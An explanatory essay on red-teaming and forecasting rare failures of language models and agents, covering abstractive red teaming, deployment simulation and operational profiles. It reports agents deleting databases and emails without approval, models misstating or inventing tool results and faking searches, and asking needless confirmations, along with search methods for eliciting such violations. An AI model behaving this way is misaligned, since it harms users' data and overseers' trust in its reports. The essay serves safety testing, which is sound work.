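An agent may delete the files in one run of a scenario and ask for confirmation in the next. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing it at random from a probability distribution. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received different verdicts across those combinations. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, verdicts varied for 5 to 12 percent of the requests, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

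Newer and much larger models also vary between runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89 percent of the tasks but all 20 times on only 17.60 percent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31 percent of single runs and in all 20 runs on 46.89 percent of the tasks. Failing to finish a task isn't necessarily harmful, but these figures show that a single run reveals little about a model's behavior.

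A scenario therefore has a failure rate, and the tester needs to set the rate above which it counts as a breach. If a single failure were enough, the result would depend on how often the tester tries. A scenario with a failure rate of 0.1 percent will probably pass a test of 100 runs, yet it has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that many requests have a small failure rate, often below 1 percent, including requests that the model nearly always refuses. Without a limit on the rate, a tester who ran enough trials could call almost any of them a breach.

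The limit should depend on the harm. A company might tolerate a rude reply in 1 percent of runs but not the loss of a customer database. Stricter limits take more runs to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure, and for 0.1 percent about 3,000. Much lower rates require estimation methods that do not rely on failures occurring by chance. In one experiment in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), direct sampling produced no failures for most of the cases tested.

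### What belongs in the scenario

For a chatbot that answers one question, the scenario may be little more than the question. An agent's scenario also needs to include the situation in which it acts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. A test without the freeze could not have reproduced the failure.

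In the other, an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She attributed this to the agent summarising its conversation history and losing her instruction to wait for approval. If a tester had copied only her last request into a fresh conversation, there would have been no earlier instruction to lose. The earlier turns therefore belong in the scenario, at a realistic length, along with the agent's method of shortening them.

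Tools and permissions affect what the agent can do and what the grader can see. A dedicated deletion tool records which email it deleted, so a program can check each deletion against the user's approvals. A general command line may not provide that record. A program can flag an unapproved command but cannot determine from the command alone which files it will delete. The agent's behavior also depends on the state of the environment. In *InfraBench*, some agents deleted live data from a database or wiped one of its machines to force it to rejoin the others after a network fault. They would have had no reason to do so in a test environment where everything worked.

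Conditions the tester doesn't fix can vary from run to run, and the failure rate averages over them. τ-bench fixes the user's instructions and the database, but a language model plays the user and words the messages differently each time. This works well for finding out how an agent treats customers in general, but poorly for finding the one phrase that makes it cancel the wrong booking. Fixing more conditions makes a failure easier to reproduce but also makes the scenario less probable.

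### Why a floor on single prompts fails

The obvious way to apply a plausibility floor to text is to take a language model as the reference distribution and calculate how probable each prompt is. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the prompt. In terms of log perplexity, the average negative log probability per token, a prompt of n tokens has probability

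P(prompt) = e^(−n × log perplexity)

An ordinary request of 50 tokens might have a log perplexity of 3, which gives it a probability of e^(−150), or about 10^(−65). Even a service that handled a trillion requests a day would expect to wait about 10^53 days to see that exact text. Practically every other request of that length is similarly improbable, so any meaningful probability floor excludes them all.

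A probability floor low enough to admit 50-token requests would mainly favor short strings. A 10-token string with a log perplexity of 6 might be close to gibberish, but its probability is e^(−60), or about 10^(−26), which is about 10^39 times that of the ordinary 50-token request.

Log perplexity divides a text's negative log probability by its number of tokens, which removes the effect of length. ASTPrompter, an automated red-teaming method, uses it to favour prompts that people might plausibly write. But log perplexity measures how predictable a text's tokens are on average and doesn't measure how often the text will occur. Two prompts of 10 and 50 tokens can both have a log perplexity of 3, although the shorter is 10^52 times as probable. An average can also hide a strange passage. If a 500-token message contains 490 tokens at 3 and a bizarre string of 10 tokens at 15, its log perplexity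 is 3.24, barely above that of an ordinary message.

The number of risk factors causes a similar problem for banks, but a bank can leave irrelevant factors at their averages. Words have no average value, so every request has to use particular words, and each one lowers the request's probability even if it has nothing to do with the failure.

The remedy is to stop judging single texts. Millions of different messages ask an agent to clear out an old folder, and it makes little difference whether any one of them ever recurs. The tester can group them into a class and add up their probabilities:

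P(class) = Σ P(scenario), over all scenarios in the class

If one task in a thousand is a request to clear out a folder, that class of requests has a probability of 0.001, however improbable each wording is. The tester can estimate this probability by counting such requests in a sample of real tasks. The failure rate of the class is the share of runs that fail when the tester draws scenarios from the class in their natural proportions. Unlike a floor on single prompts, a plausibility floor on classes can separate common situations from rare ones.

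### Abstractive red teaming

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the most developed search over classes, in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. They argue that fixed test sets are too small to catch rare failures, and that optimising individual prompts finds texts that users are unlikely to write. They instead search for categories of requests, described in plain sentences such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

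Rahn and colleagues began with 1.4 million user requests from public datasets, mostly WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. A language model described each request in ten sentences covering features such as topic, tone and format, and each category is a small group of these sentences. The researchers then trained two generators on this data. The *category generator* produces categories in roughly the proportions found in the data, and the *query generator* writes realistic requests that fit a given category. Together they act as a reference distribution, although the researchers do not use that term.

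Rahn and colleagues graded replies against 12 principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The principles forbid, among other things, racism, support for illegal acts, threats to humanity and claims to have a body or a childhood. For each principle, a judge compared pairs of requests and replies and picked the worse violation. They used these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives every reply a score. If one reply scores 2 points higher than another, the judge is expected to pick it as the worse violation about 88 percent of the time. A separate *filter model* measures how openly a request asks for bad behaviour. When the filter is on, requests that ask too openly receive the lowest score, so the search has to find failures that innocent users might run into.

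They built two search algorithms:

- Category-Level RL (CRL) uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to change the category generator so that it produces higher-scoring categories. The query generator stays as it was, which keeps the individual requests natural.
- Query-Category Iteration (QCI) changes no model. It keeps the five highest-scoring requests and replies found so far and has a language model describe in five sentences what the requests have in common. It then draws new requests from subsets of those sentences and from random categories, and repeats.

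The baseline was random sampling from the original category generator, which resembles waiting for failures in ordinary use. Each method could send 102,400 requests to the model under test. For two of the models, the table gives the average score of the best category found without the filter. Scores can be compared only within a principle.

| Principle | Model | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
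| No threats to humanity | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| No threats to humanity | GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal acts | Llama 3.1 8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| No support for illegal acts | GPT-4.1 Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| No religious discrimination | GPT-4.1 Mini | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

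Both algorithms beat random sampling in every comparison, including all 12 principles on Llama. CRL usually ended slightly ahead, while QCI found good categories with fewer requests. These scores show that the search is efficient, but not that its results are realistic. With the filter off, CRL's best category for making GPT-4.1 Mini abusive had more than ten conditions, including strong profanity in Spanish and an explicit instruction to be rude.

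The filtered searches produced the more worrying results. GPT-4.1 Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks when asked for prison survival tools. Claude Opus 4.1, asked for business ideas in the unofficial but legal grey market for cars, suggested staging accidents for insurance fraud. When asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of future technology, Llama often predicted that AI would rule humanity. Claude Sonnet 4 described childhood memories as its own in casual Chinese essays about the Spring Festival. The tests also included Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, but the numerical comparison covers only four of the seven models.

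A reward score isn't a failure rate, so for some categories Rahn and colleagues replaced the broad principle with a narrow yes/no question. One category, tested on Claude 3.5 Haiku, consisted of requests in Russian for a set number of disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. The principle was "The assistant should not be racist", but the judge decided only whether the reply asserted that migrants are problematic. Haiku's replies did so in 29 percent of cases.

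Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, ran a related search on somewhat newer models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1. To test whether the failures depended on exact wording, they reworded each of the worst prompts 20 times and drew 100 replies to each version. Failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent and fell only slightly with rewording. This is good evidence that the failures are tied to types of requests rather than particular phrasings.

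Abstractive red teaming still lacks a plausibility floor. Rahn and colleagues give no figures for how common their categories are in real use, so nobody can tell whether the Paris problem affects one request in ten thousand or one in a billion. In finance terms, CRL looks for the stressed distribution with the highest expected loss without limiting relative entropy. Rahn and colleagues tried penalising departures from the original category generator but dropped the penalty because it made training unstable. The generator's own probabilities could not supply the missing figures either, because they measure how likely a description is as a piece of text, so the problem of length recurs. The direct solution would be to count how many requests in a fresh sample fit each category.

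The method also covers only the first message of a conversation, with no tools, permissions or files. Extending it to agents would require generators for all of these, and therefore records of how agents are used.

### How broad a class should be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sometimes deletes files without permission.

| Class of scenario | Share of tasks | Failure rate | Breaches per million tasks | Failures expected in 100 runs |
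|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any request to delete files | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| The same, after the agent has summarised a long conversation | 0.01% | 8% | 8 | 8 |
| One exact 50-token request of the second kind | about 10^(−65) | 40% | practically 0 | 40 |

A tester who ran 100 scenarios from the first class would probably see no failures and move on. But 8 of the 10 breaches per million tasks come from the second class, where the problem would be obvious within 100 runs. The exact request in the last row fails most often, but fixing only that request would not protect anyone.

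No single measure selects the middle row. If the tester maximises the failure rate, the search can keep adding conditions, as CRL did. If the tester maximises breaches per million tasks, the broadest class always ranks first, because it contains every breach in the smaller classes inside it. The tester has to constrain one quantity and maximise the other, much as banks do. To find the worst plausible case, the search maximises the failure rate among classes that meet a minimum share of tasks. To find the most likely breach, it maximises the share of tasks among classes that break a failure-rate limit. In the table, only the middle row both accounts for at least one task in 100,000 and breaks a failure-rate limit of 1 percent.

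A practical way to find this middle is to start with a narrow class that fails often and remove conditions one at a time. Rahn and colleagues did this with the Spring Festival essays, removing the condition that mattered least each time, and the failure rate fell as the class grew. They also replaced single conditions in the Paris category, such as the language or the city, and every change lowered the rate. If they had also counted how many real requests fit each version, they could have stopped at the broadest class that still exceeded a chosen limit.

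A tester can abuse a floor on classes by merging an exotic scenario with enough everyday ones to lift the class above the floor. If the system always fails in the exotic scenario, the merged class may still exceed the limit on the failure rate. Both research groups largely avoid this because they define a class by conditions that must all hold. Murray and colleagues also draw the conditions from a list compiled before the search begins.

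## Reference distributions drawn from recorded use

A plausibility floor on classes of scenarios works only if the tester knows how common each class is. A developer with an earlier model in use can count each class in that model's logs. But people may use the next model differently, and the tester may fail to recreate the conditions in which that model will be used. OpenAI has measured both errors with a method it calls deployment simulation.

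Deployment simulation samples ordinary conversations and counts how often the new model misbehaves, without searching for failures. It could supply the reference distribution for a reverse stress test, but combining the two methods remains a proposal.

### How deployment simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps. Suppose OpenAI plans to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4.

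1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, which gives the *prefix*, and removes everything after it.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to the real product as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that the team has not yet listed.
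4. The team fixes its grading instructions, and a language model uses them to label every reply. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast for GPT-5.4.
5. After release, the same grader labels real GPT-5.4 replies, and the team compares the result with the forecast.

The forecast estimates the same kind of sum as the general formula for the chance of a breach:

forecast = Σ P(prefix among GPT-5.2's conversations) × P(breach | prefix, GPT-5.4)

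The team doesn't have to calculate P(prefix), because random sampling already gives common kinds of conversation more weight. It therefore doesn't matter that every exact text is extremely improbable. But with one new reply per prefix, the method estimates only the average breach rate over all conversations. It cannot show whether a particular prefix leads to a breach in 1 percent of runs or in 50. To follow up a flagged reply, a red team would have to rerun its prefix many times and then work out which class of scenarios the prefix belongs to.

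The simulation also stops after one reply, so it leaves out how users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. One reply is probably enough to catch a false claim, but perhaps not a harm that builds up over a long conversation. Real prefixes also give a model far fewer signs that it is being tested than handwritten evaluations do.

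### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment or extremist propaganda, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

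The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but according to its appendix, only the first set, filed on 6 March 2026, preceded the release. The team then improved the simulation and filed its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

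For comparison, the team used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. This set covers only forbidden content. Across the three releases, the real rate of such content changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

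Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, but the real rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Without those three cases, the sampled conversations would score 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 of 10, a modest lead on very few cases. Still, the extremism result shows a weakness of fixed tests. Once every model passes, the test can no longer detect a change, but a fresh sample of conversations sometimes can.

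Forecast rates also correlated with actual rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 combinations of category and release. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 15 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 10. An error of that size matters little to a tester who needs to know whether a failure happens once in a thousand replies or once in a million.

### Where the forecasts failed

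The team had also predicted that its GPT-5.4 forecasts would beat a much simpler rule: assume that the new model misbehaves exactly as often as the old one. The results gave no support for this (p = 0.66). Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were correct. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

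| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few categories dominate the average. The large gain on the forecast about tool results almost exactly offsets the loss on the forecast about fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit, but simulation would trail slightly even without it.

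Williams and colleagues point out that the simple rule was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. Simulation came closer than the rule to the real rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. The first result is less reassuring than it looks, because a developer cannot know before release which rates will change, and the simple rule is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those 11 categories.

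Simulation gave better estimates of the GPT-5.4 rate than the difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the team does not treat this result as confirmation, because it had corrected an error in the competing estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. That was more than triple GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, whereas the forecast had implied a large improvement. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current system.

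Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence that the audit can discover a new misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team's later audit of a simulated release of that model found it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

### The wrong conversations or the wrong environment

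To find out why forecasts missed, the team ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own conversations. This allows a tester to split the total error into two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes / actual rate)

The first factor compares two simulations that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures the effect of changes in how people use the model. The second compares a simulation with reality for the same model and the same kind of conversation. If the test environment were perfect, this factor would be 1, apart from chance variation.

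For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed this difference.

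A good reference distribution over conversations is not enough to make a test realistic, because conversation logs only partly record the tools, permissions and state of the environment. A tester could reproduce every user message exactly and still badly misjudge a failure because the browser behaves differently in the test.

The small effect of the prefixes shouldn't be taken as a general rule either. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same product. If the new model had gained the ability to manage people's files, users would have started making requests that didn't appear in any earlier log. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after such a jump in capability. The two errors can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both parts of the simulation are accurate.

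A developer can do part of this check before a release by rerunning the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, includes such a comparison for GPT-5.4. Because the results differed, OpenAI called the system experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. A red team could run the same comparison before it starts a search. If ordinary failures occur at the wrong rate in the test environment, the team has little reason to trust it on unusual ones.

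### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's environment is even harder to recreate. A single coding task may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services. The tester usually cannot restore all of these to their earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's answer is to have another language model play the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The original agent used GPT-5.4, and the team reran the final part of each task with GPT-5.5. The simulator had four aids:

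- It could read the original run, so an identical command could get an identical response, including any temporary fault.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could run commands in it, as long as they needed nothing from outside.
- It could look up responses to similar commands in other conversations.
- It had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real and the simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. The GPT-5.4 judge picked it in 11.6 percent of cases without the aids and in 49.5 percent with all four.

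This result is impressive, but it measures only whether typical runs look real. The record of the original run is less useful when the new model takes a different path, as it probably would in a breach. If the earlier agent left a database alone and the new one deletes it, the logs contain no record of how the real system would have responded. The simulator may therefore be least reliable when simulating breaches, which matter most to a red team.

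Comparing failure rates gives more direct evidence. When the team reran GPT-5.4 on its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates roughly within the margin of error of the real rates. This result supports using the simulator for common failures but is little evidence about rare ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method. On 54,218 internal Codex tasks, a monitoring model flagged 34 runs by GPT-6 Astra as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misalignment includes deleting cloud data without the user's approval. A judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, so the simulation was realistic but still distinguishable from real use. OpenAI treats the figures mainly as evidence about use inside the company, since outside customers give the agent different work.

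### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public dataset that also supplied many of the requests for abstractive red teaming. It contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. The team took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

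Estimates based on WildChat had a mean error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent private data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent for guessing. This is surprisingly good for two-year-old conversations with much weaker models. The estimates are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a modest change between releases.

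Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report somewhat larger errors than the paper. For the misalignment categories, their mean error is 3.6-fold when graders can see the model's written reasoning and 4.0-fold when they cannot, compared with 2.5-fold and 3.1-fold in the paper. They attribute such differences to the extra models in their analysis, which adds o3 and GPT-5 to the paper's three. They also track 19 categories instead of 20. Graders often rely on the reasoning to detect dishonesty, but outsiders usually cannot see it. Both analyses suggest that losing access to it increases errors modestly on average, and the increase in the paper is not statistically significant. The increase is much larger for some categories, and errors in forecasting how often models conceal uncertainty roughly tripled.

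WildChat is weakest on failures connected with agents. Sheahan and Carroll identify six such categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, and report that their errors were about 37 times as large as those of the other categories. A multiplicative error can't be below 1, so the six categories would need an average error of at least 37-fold, yet the mean for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six, is 3.6-fold. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, and a few very large errors may account for the higher one. The 37-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to the typical error, but the weakness seems real, because these categories also did significantly worse on a separate score that allows for chance variation in rare events.

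The likely cause is that about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting. The real rates in the comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are much less common than in Codex. WildChat would probably do even worse for a coding agent, because it contains no permissions to misuse or files to delete.

Public data allows comparisons between companies, which cannot share their logs with each other. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic test conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings almost matched. Petri tests for severe misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, so the match could mean that ordinary conversations reveal severe risks too.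 Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common failures may drive both rankings. If so, a good rank on WildChat would be weak evidence that a model avoids the rare breaches a red team looks for.

### Choices left to the tester

Building a reference distribution from logs requires choosing how far back to go. Williams and colleagues used long windows, including more than three months of conversations with GPT-5, to cover more kinds of use and seasonal changes. They later found that misbehaviour rates in the typical category varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. This suggests that the most recent conversations give better forecasts, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation.

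A reverse stress test may need a different window of logs than a forecast does. A forecast for the next two weeks should resemble the last two, but a plausibility floor should also admit conditions that recur only occasionally, such as an office clearing out old folders at year's end. If the window covers only March, that class has a recorded share of zero. A sensible compromise might be to estimate the shares of common classes from recent logs and those of seasonal classes from a full year.

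The tester must also decide which conversations to leave out. The ChatGPT sample contained only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, OpenAI employees, Codex and customers who connect their own software to the models. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons, and Temporary Chats, which some people presumably use for subjects they don't want on record. Each exclusion has a good reason, but together they remove most agent tasks and probably many sensitive conversations.

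If usage logs leave out a group of users, the reference distribution gives that group's scenarios a probability of zero, so they can never enter the search. A red team that uses such logs should list the exclusions next to its results. It also needs a separate reference distribution for any excluded group that the new model will serve.

Protecting privacy can distort a test. OpenAI automatically removes identifying details from a conversation before rerunning it. Fabricated facts seemed to become more common in the GPT-5.5 results, but OpenAI suspects that this removal was producing false alarms. Presumably, a model that refers to a detail missing from the edited conversation can appear to have invented it.

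Privacy also limits what a red team can publish. Williams and colleagues report only aggregate rates, but a reverse stress test produces a scenario, and OpenAI cannot publish a customer's conversation. It could instead describe the class of scenario, such as "requests to clear out a shared folder after a long conversation", and report the class's share of tasks and failure rate. Other testers could then write new scenarios that fit the description.

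Even then, outsiders would have to trust the company that holds the logs, since it also chooses the time window, the exclusions and the graders. Publishing forecasts before release and checking them afterwards, as Williams and colleagues recommend, would make that trust easier to justify. For example, the GPT-5.5 system card forecasts that about 0.056 percent of the model's replies would potentially violate OpenAI's harassment policy. This figure excludes the effect of OpenAI's other safeguards, which should lower the rate users see. To check the forecast, OpenAI would have to measure replies before those safeguards act on them.

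## Reference distributions where no use has been recorded

Logs of past use are no guide to tasks that a system could not do before. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent has answered questions about orders for a year, and the shop now plans to let it issue refunds. Customers may have asked it for refunds before, but the logs contain no task in which it could grant one. A reference distribution counted from those logs, or a deployment simulation that replays them, assigns every such task a probability of zero, so the search never reaches a case in which the agent refunds the wrong person.

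The tester has to put some probability on the new tasks by other means. It helps to separate how often the agent will use its new permission from what those tasks will look like:

P(scenario) = (1 − w) × P_old(scenario) + w × P_new(scenario)

P_old comes from the logs, w is the share of tasks that will involve a refund, and P_new is the distribution of scenarios within that share. If the true w is 6 percent and the tester assumed 3, every refund scenario is twice as common as the tester thinks, but the order of likelihood among them stays the same. An error in P_new can do more damage, because P_new may then give a common situation almost no probability.

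The formula also assumes that the old tasks keep their proportions. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) warn that new features can change how often people use existing ones. Customers who can get a refund from the agent may stop asking it how to return a parcel.

### Records of the same work

The shop's staff have presumably issued refunds for years. Their case records show who asked, for which order, for how much, and what had gone wrong before. A tester can estimate both w and P_new from these records, including odd combinations nobody would have thought of.

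The weakness of staff records is that they contain requests people made to other people. A customer who would be embarrassed to ask an employee for a third refund in a month may not hesitate to ask an agent. Staff also sort requests before recording them, so some, such as those from callers who can't name the order, may be missing. And case records rarely include what the employee had permission to do, which an agent's scenario needs. After launch, these errors would show up as kinds of request that are missing from the staff records, or whose share of requests differs from their share in the records by a large factor.

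Similar software is the other obvious source. The shop may have a refund form on its website, or a supplier may have data from agents at other shops. A form is closer to the agent in some ways, since customers fill it in at any hour without facing anyone, but it accepts only the requests its designer foresaw. Strigini and Littlewood similarly point out that a reused software component's record in one system is little evidence of its reliability in another unless both use it in the same way.

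If a tester has both sources, comparing them is an easy check. Suppose refunds made up 4 percent of the cases staff handled but only 1.5 percent of visits to the online help page. The gap gives a rough idea of how wrong either figure could be for the agent.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories and his colleagues developed the *operational profile*, originally to make testing as realistic as possible (Musa 1996, *The Operational Profile*). A profile lists all the operations users perform with a product and the probability of each. In Musa's (1999) example of a call-forwarding service, answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager make up 18 percent of operations, unanswered ones 17 percent and fax calls 15 percent.

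Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, describe how to build a reference distribution. The team lists everyone and everything that can start an operation, including administrators and other systems, then lists the operations each can start. Somebody who knows each type of user reviews the list. The team estimates how often each operation occurs and divides that rate by the total to get the operation's probability. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred operations, and each operation takes about half an hour of staff time. The rates come from an earlier release, a similar system, logs, business data or the marketing department. If none of these helps, Musa and Williams suggest giving the operations equal probabilities or using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers.

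For the refund agent, the list of operations may be more useful than their probabilities. A tester who asks who can start a refund will think of the administrator who changes the refund limit and the warehouse system that reports a lost parcel, neither of which would appear in a log of customers' messages. But the list leaves out the state of the environment. A refund requested while the payment service is down is the same operation as any other refund, so the tester has to add such conditions separately.

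A wrong profile can be worse than none. Musa and Williams imagine a system with two operations, A and B, and a profile that assigns them 90 and 10 percent of use. Each operation has 10 faults, and the team has 10 hours to repair them at one fault an hour. If the team splits its time evenly, five faults remain in each operation, so the average weighted by use is 5. If it follows the profile and spends nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted average falls to 1.8. But if the profile is backwards and customers mostly use B, the same split leaves a weighted average of 8.2.

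Strigini and Littlewood think the accuracy of a usage profile depends on the system. Engineers who know a chemical plant or a spacecraft can often judge how frequently its control software will perform each function. Forecasts for software that people use directly are often inaccurate, because users take advantage of new functions in ways nobody foresaw. AI agents belong firmly in the second group. A system may also have no single profile. Strigini and Littlewood note that a profile for the average user of a word processor may describe no actual user, and a refund agent sold to both a clothes shop and an airline would have the same problem.

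They know of no definitive way to measure a profile's accuracy, even after the software has been in use. They still recommend comparing the profile with field data, since a gross difference is at least a warning. A small absolute error in the predicted failure rate hardly affects a claim that software fails once in a thousand uses, but it can invalidate a claim that it fails once in a million. Musa found that 20 percent of the operations in one telephone system accounted for 90 percent of use. The other 80 percent of operations accounted for only a tenth of use, and much of a search for rare breaches would take place among them, where the estimates are weakest.

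### Experts scored on known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method of gathering expert opinions that, unlike the Delphi method, checks whether the experts are good at this kind of question. Each expert answers the questions that matter, such as what share of tasks will involve a refund, along with seed questions whose answers the analyst already knows. For every question, the expert gives three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, respectively.

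A well-calibrated expert's 5-to-95 percent range should miss the true value about one time in ten. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate at least as far from the expected proportions as the expert being scored. The calculation multiplies the relative entropy between the observed and expected proportions by twice the number of questions, then compares the result with a chi-squared distribution.

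Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. The first has 1 true value below their ranges, 10 in the lower half, 8 in the upper half and 1 above, which gives a calibration score of 0.97. The second is overconfident, with 4 below, 6 in each half and 4 above, and scores 0.006. An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ones. The product is the expert's weight, and the group's answer is the weighted average of the individual distributions. The overconfident expert would have almost no influence unless their second score were enormously higher than the first expert's.

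How useful the scores are depends on the seed questions. Questions about earlier launches, such as what share of conversations used the order-history tool in its first month, would be better than retail trivia, which would only show who knows retail. A company that has launched only two or three tools has few such questions, so luck has a large effect on the scores. If the scoring has failed, then once use begins the true shares will fall outside the group's 90 percent ranges much more than a tenth of the time.

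Experts can reasonably estimate the share of refunds that go to a card other than the one used for the purchase, but they can't give a useful number for one particular forty-message conversation. Expert judgement therefore suits w and a handful of broad classes, and the detail has to come from elsewhere.

### Maximum entropy

A tester may know a few facts about the new tasks and nothing else. The maximum-entropy method picks the distribution that satisfies those facts and is otherwise as spread out as possible, in the sense of maximising

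−Σ P(x) log P(x)

The tester enters the facts as constraints, such as an average or a known share, and gets a complete distribution. If the only constraint is a list of possibilities, each gets the same probability, which is the fallback that Musa and Williams suggest. This approach is attractive because the tester adds no information beyond the stated facts.

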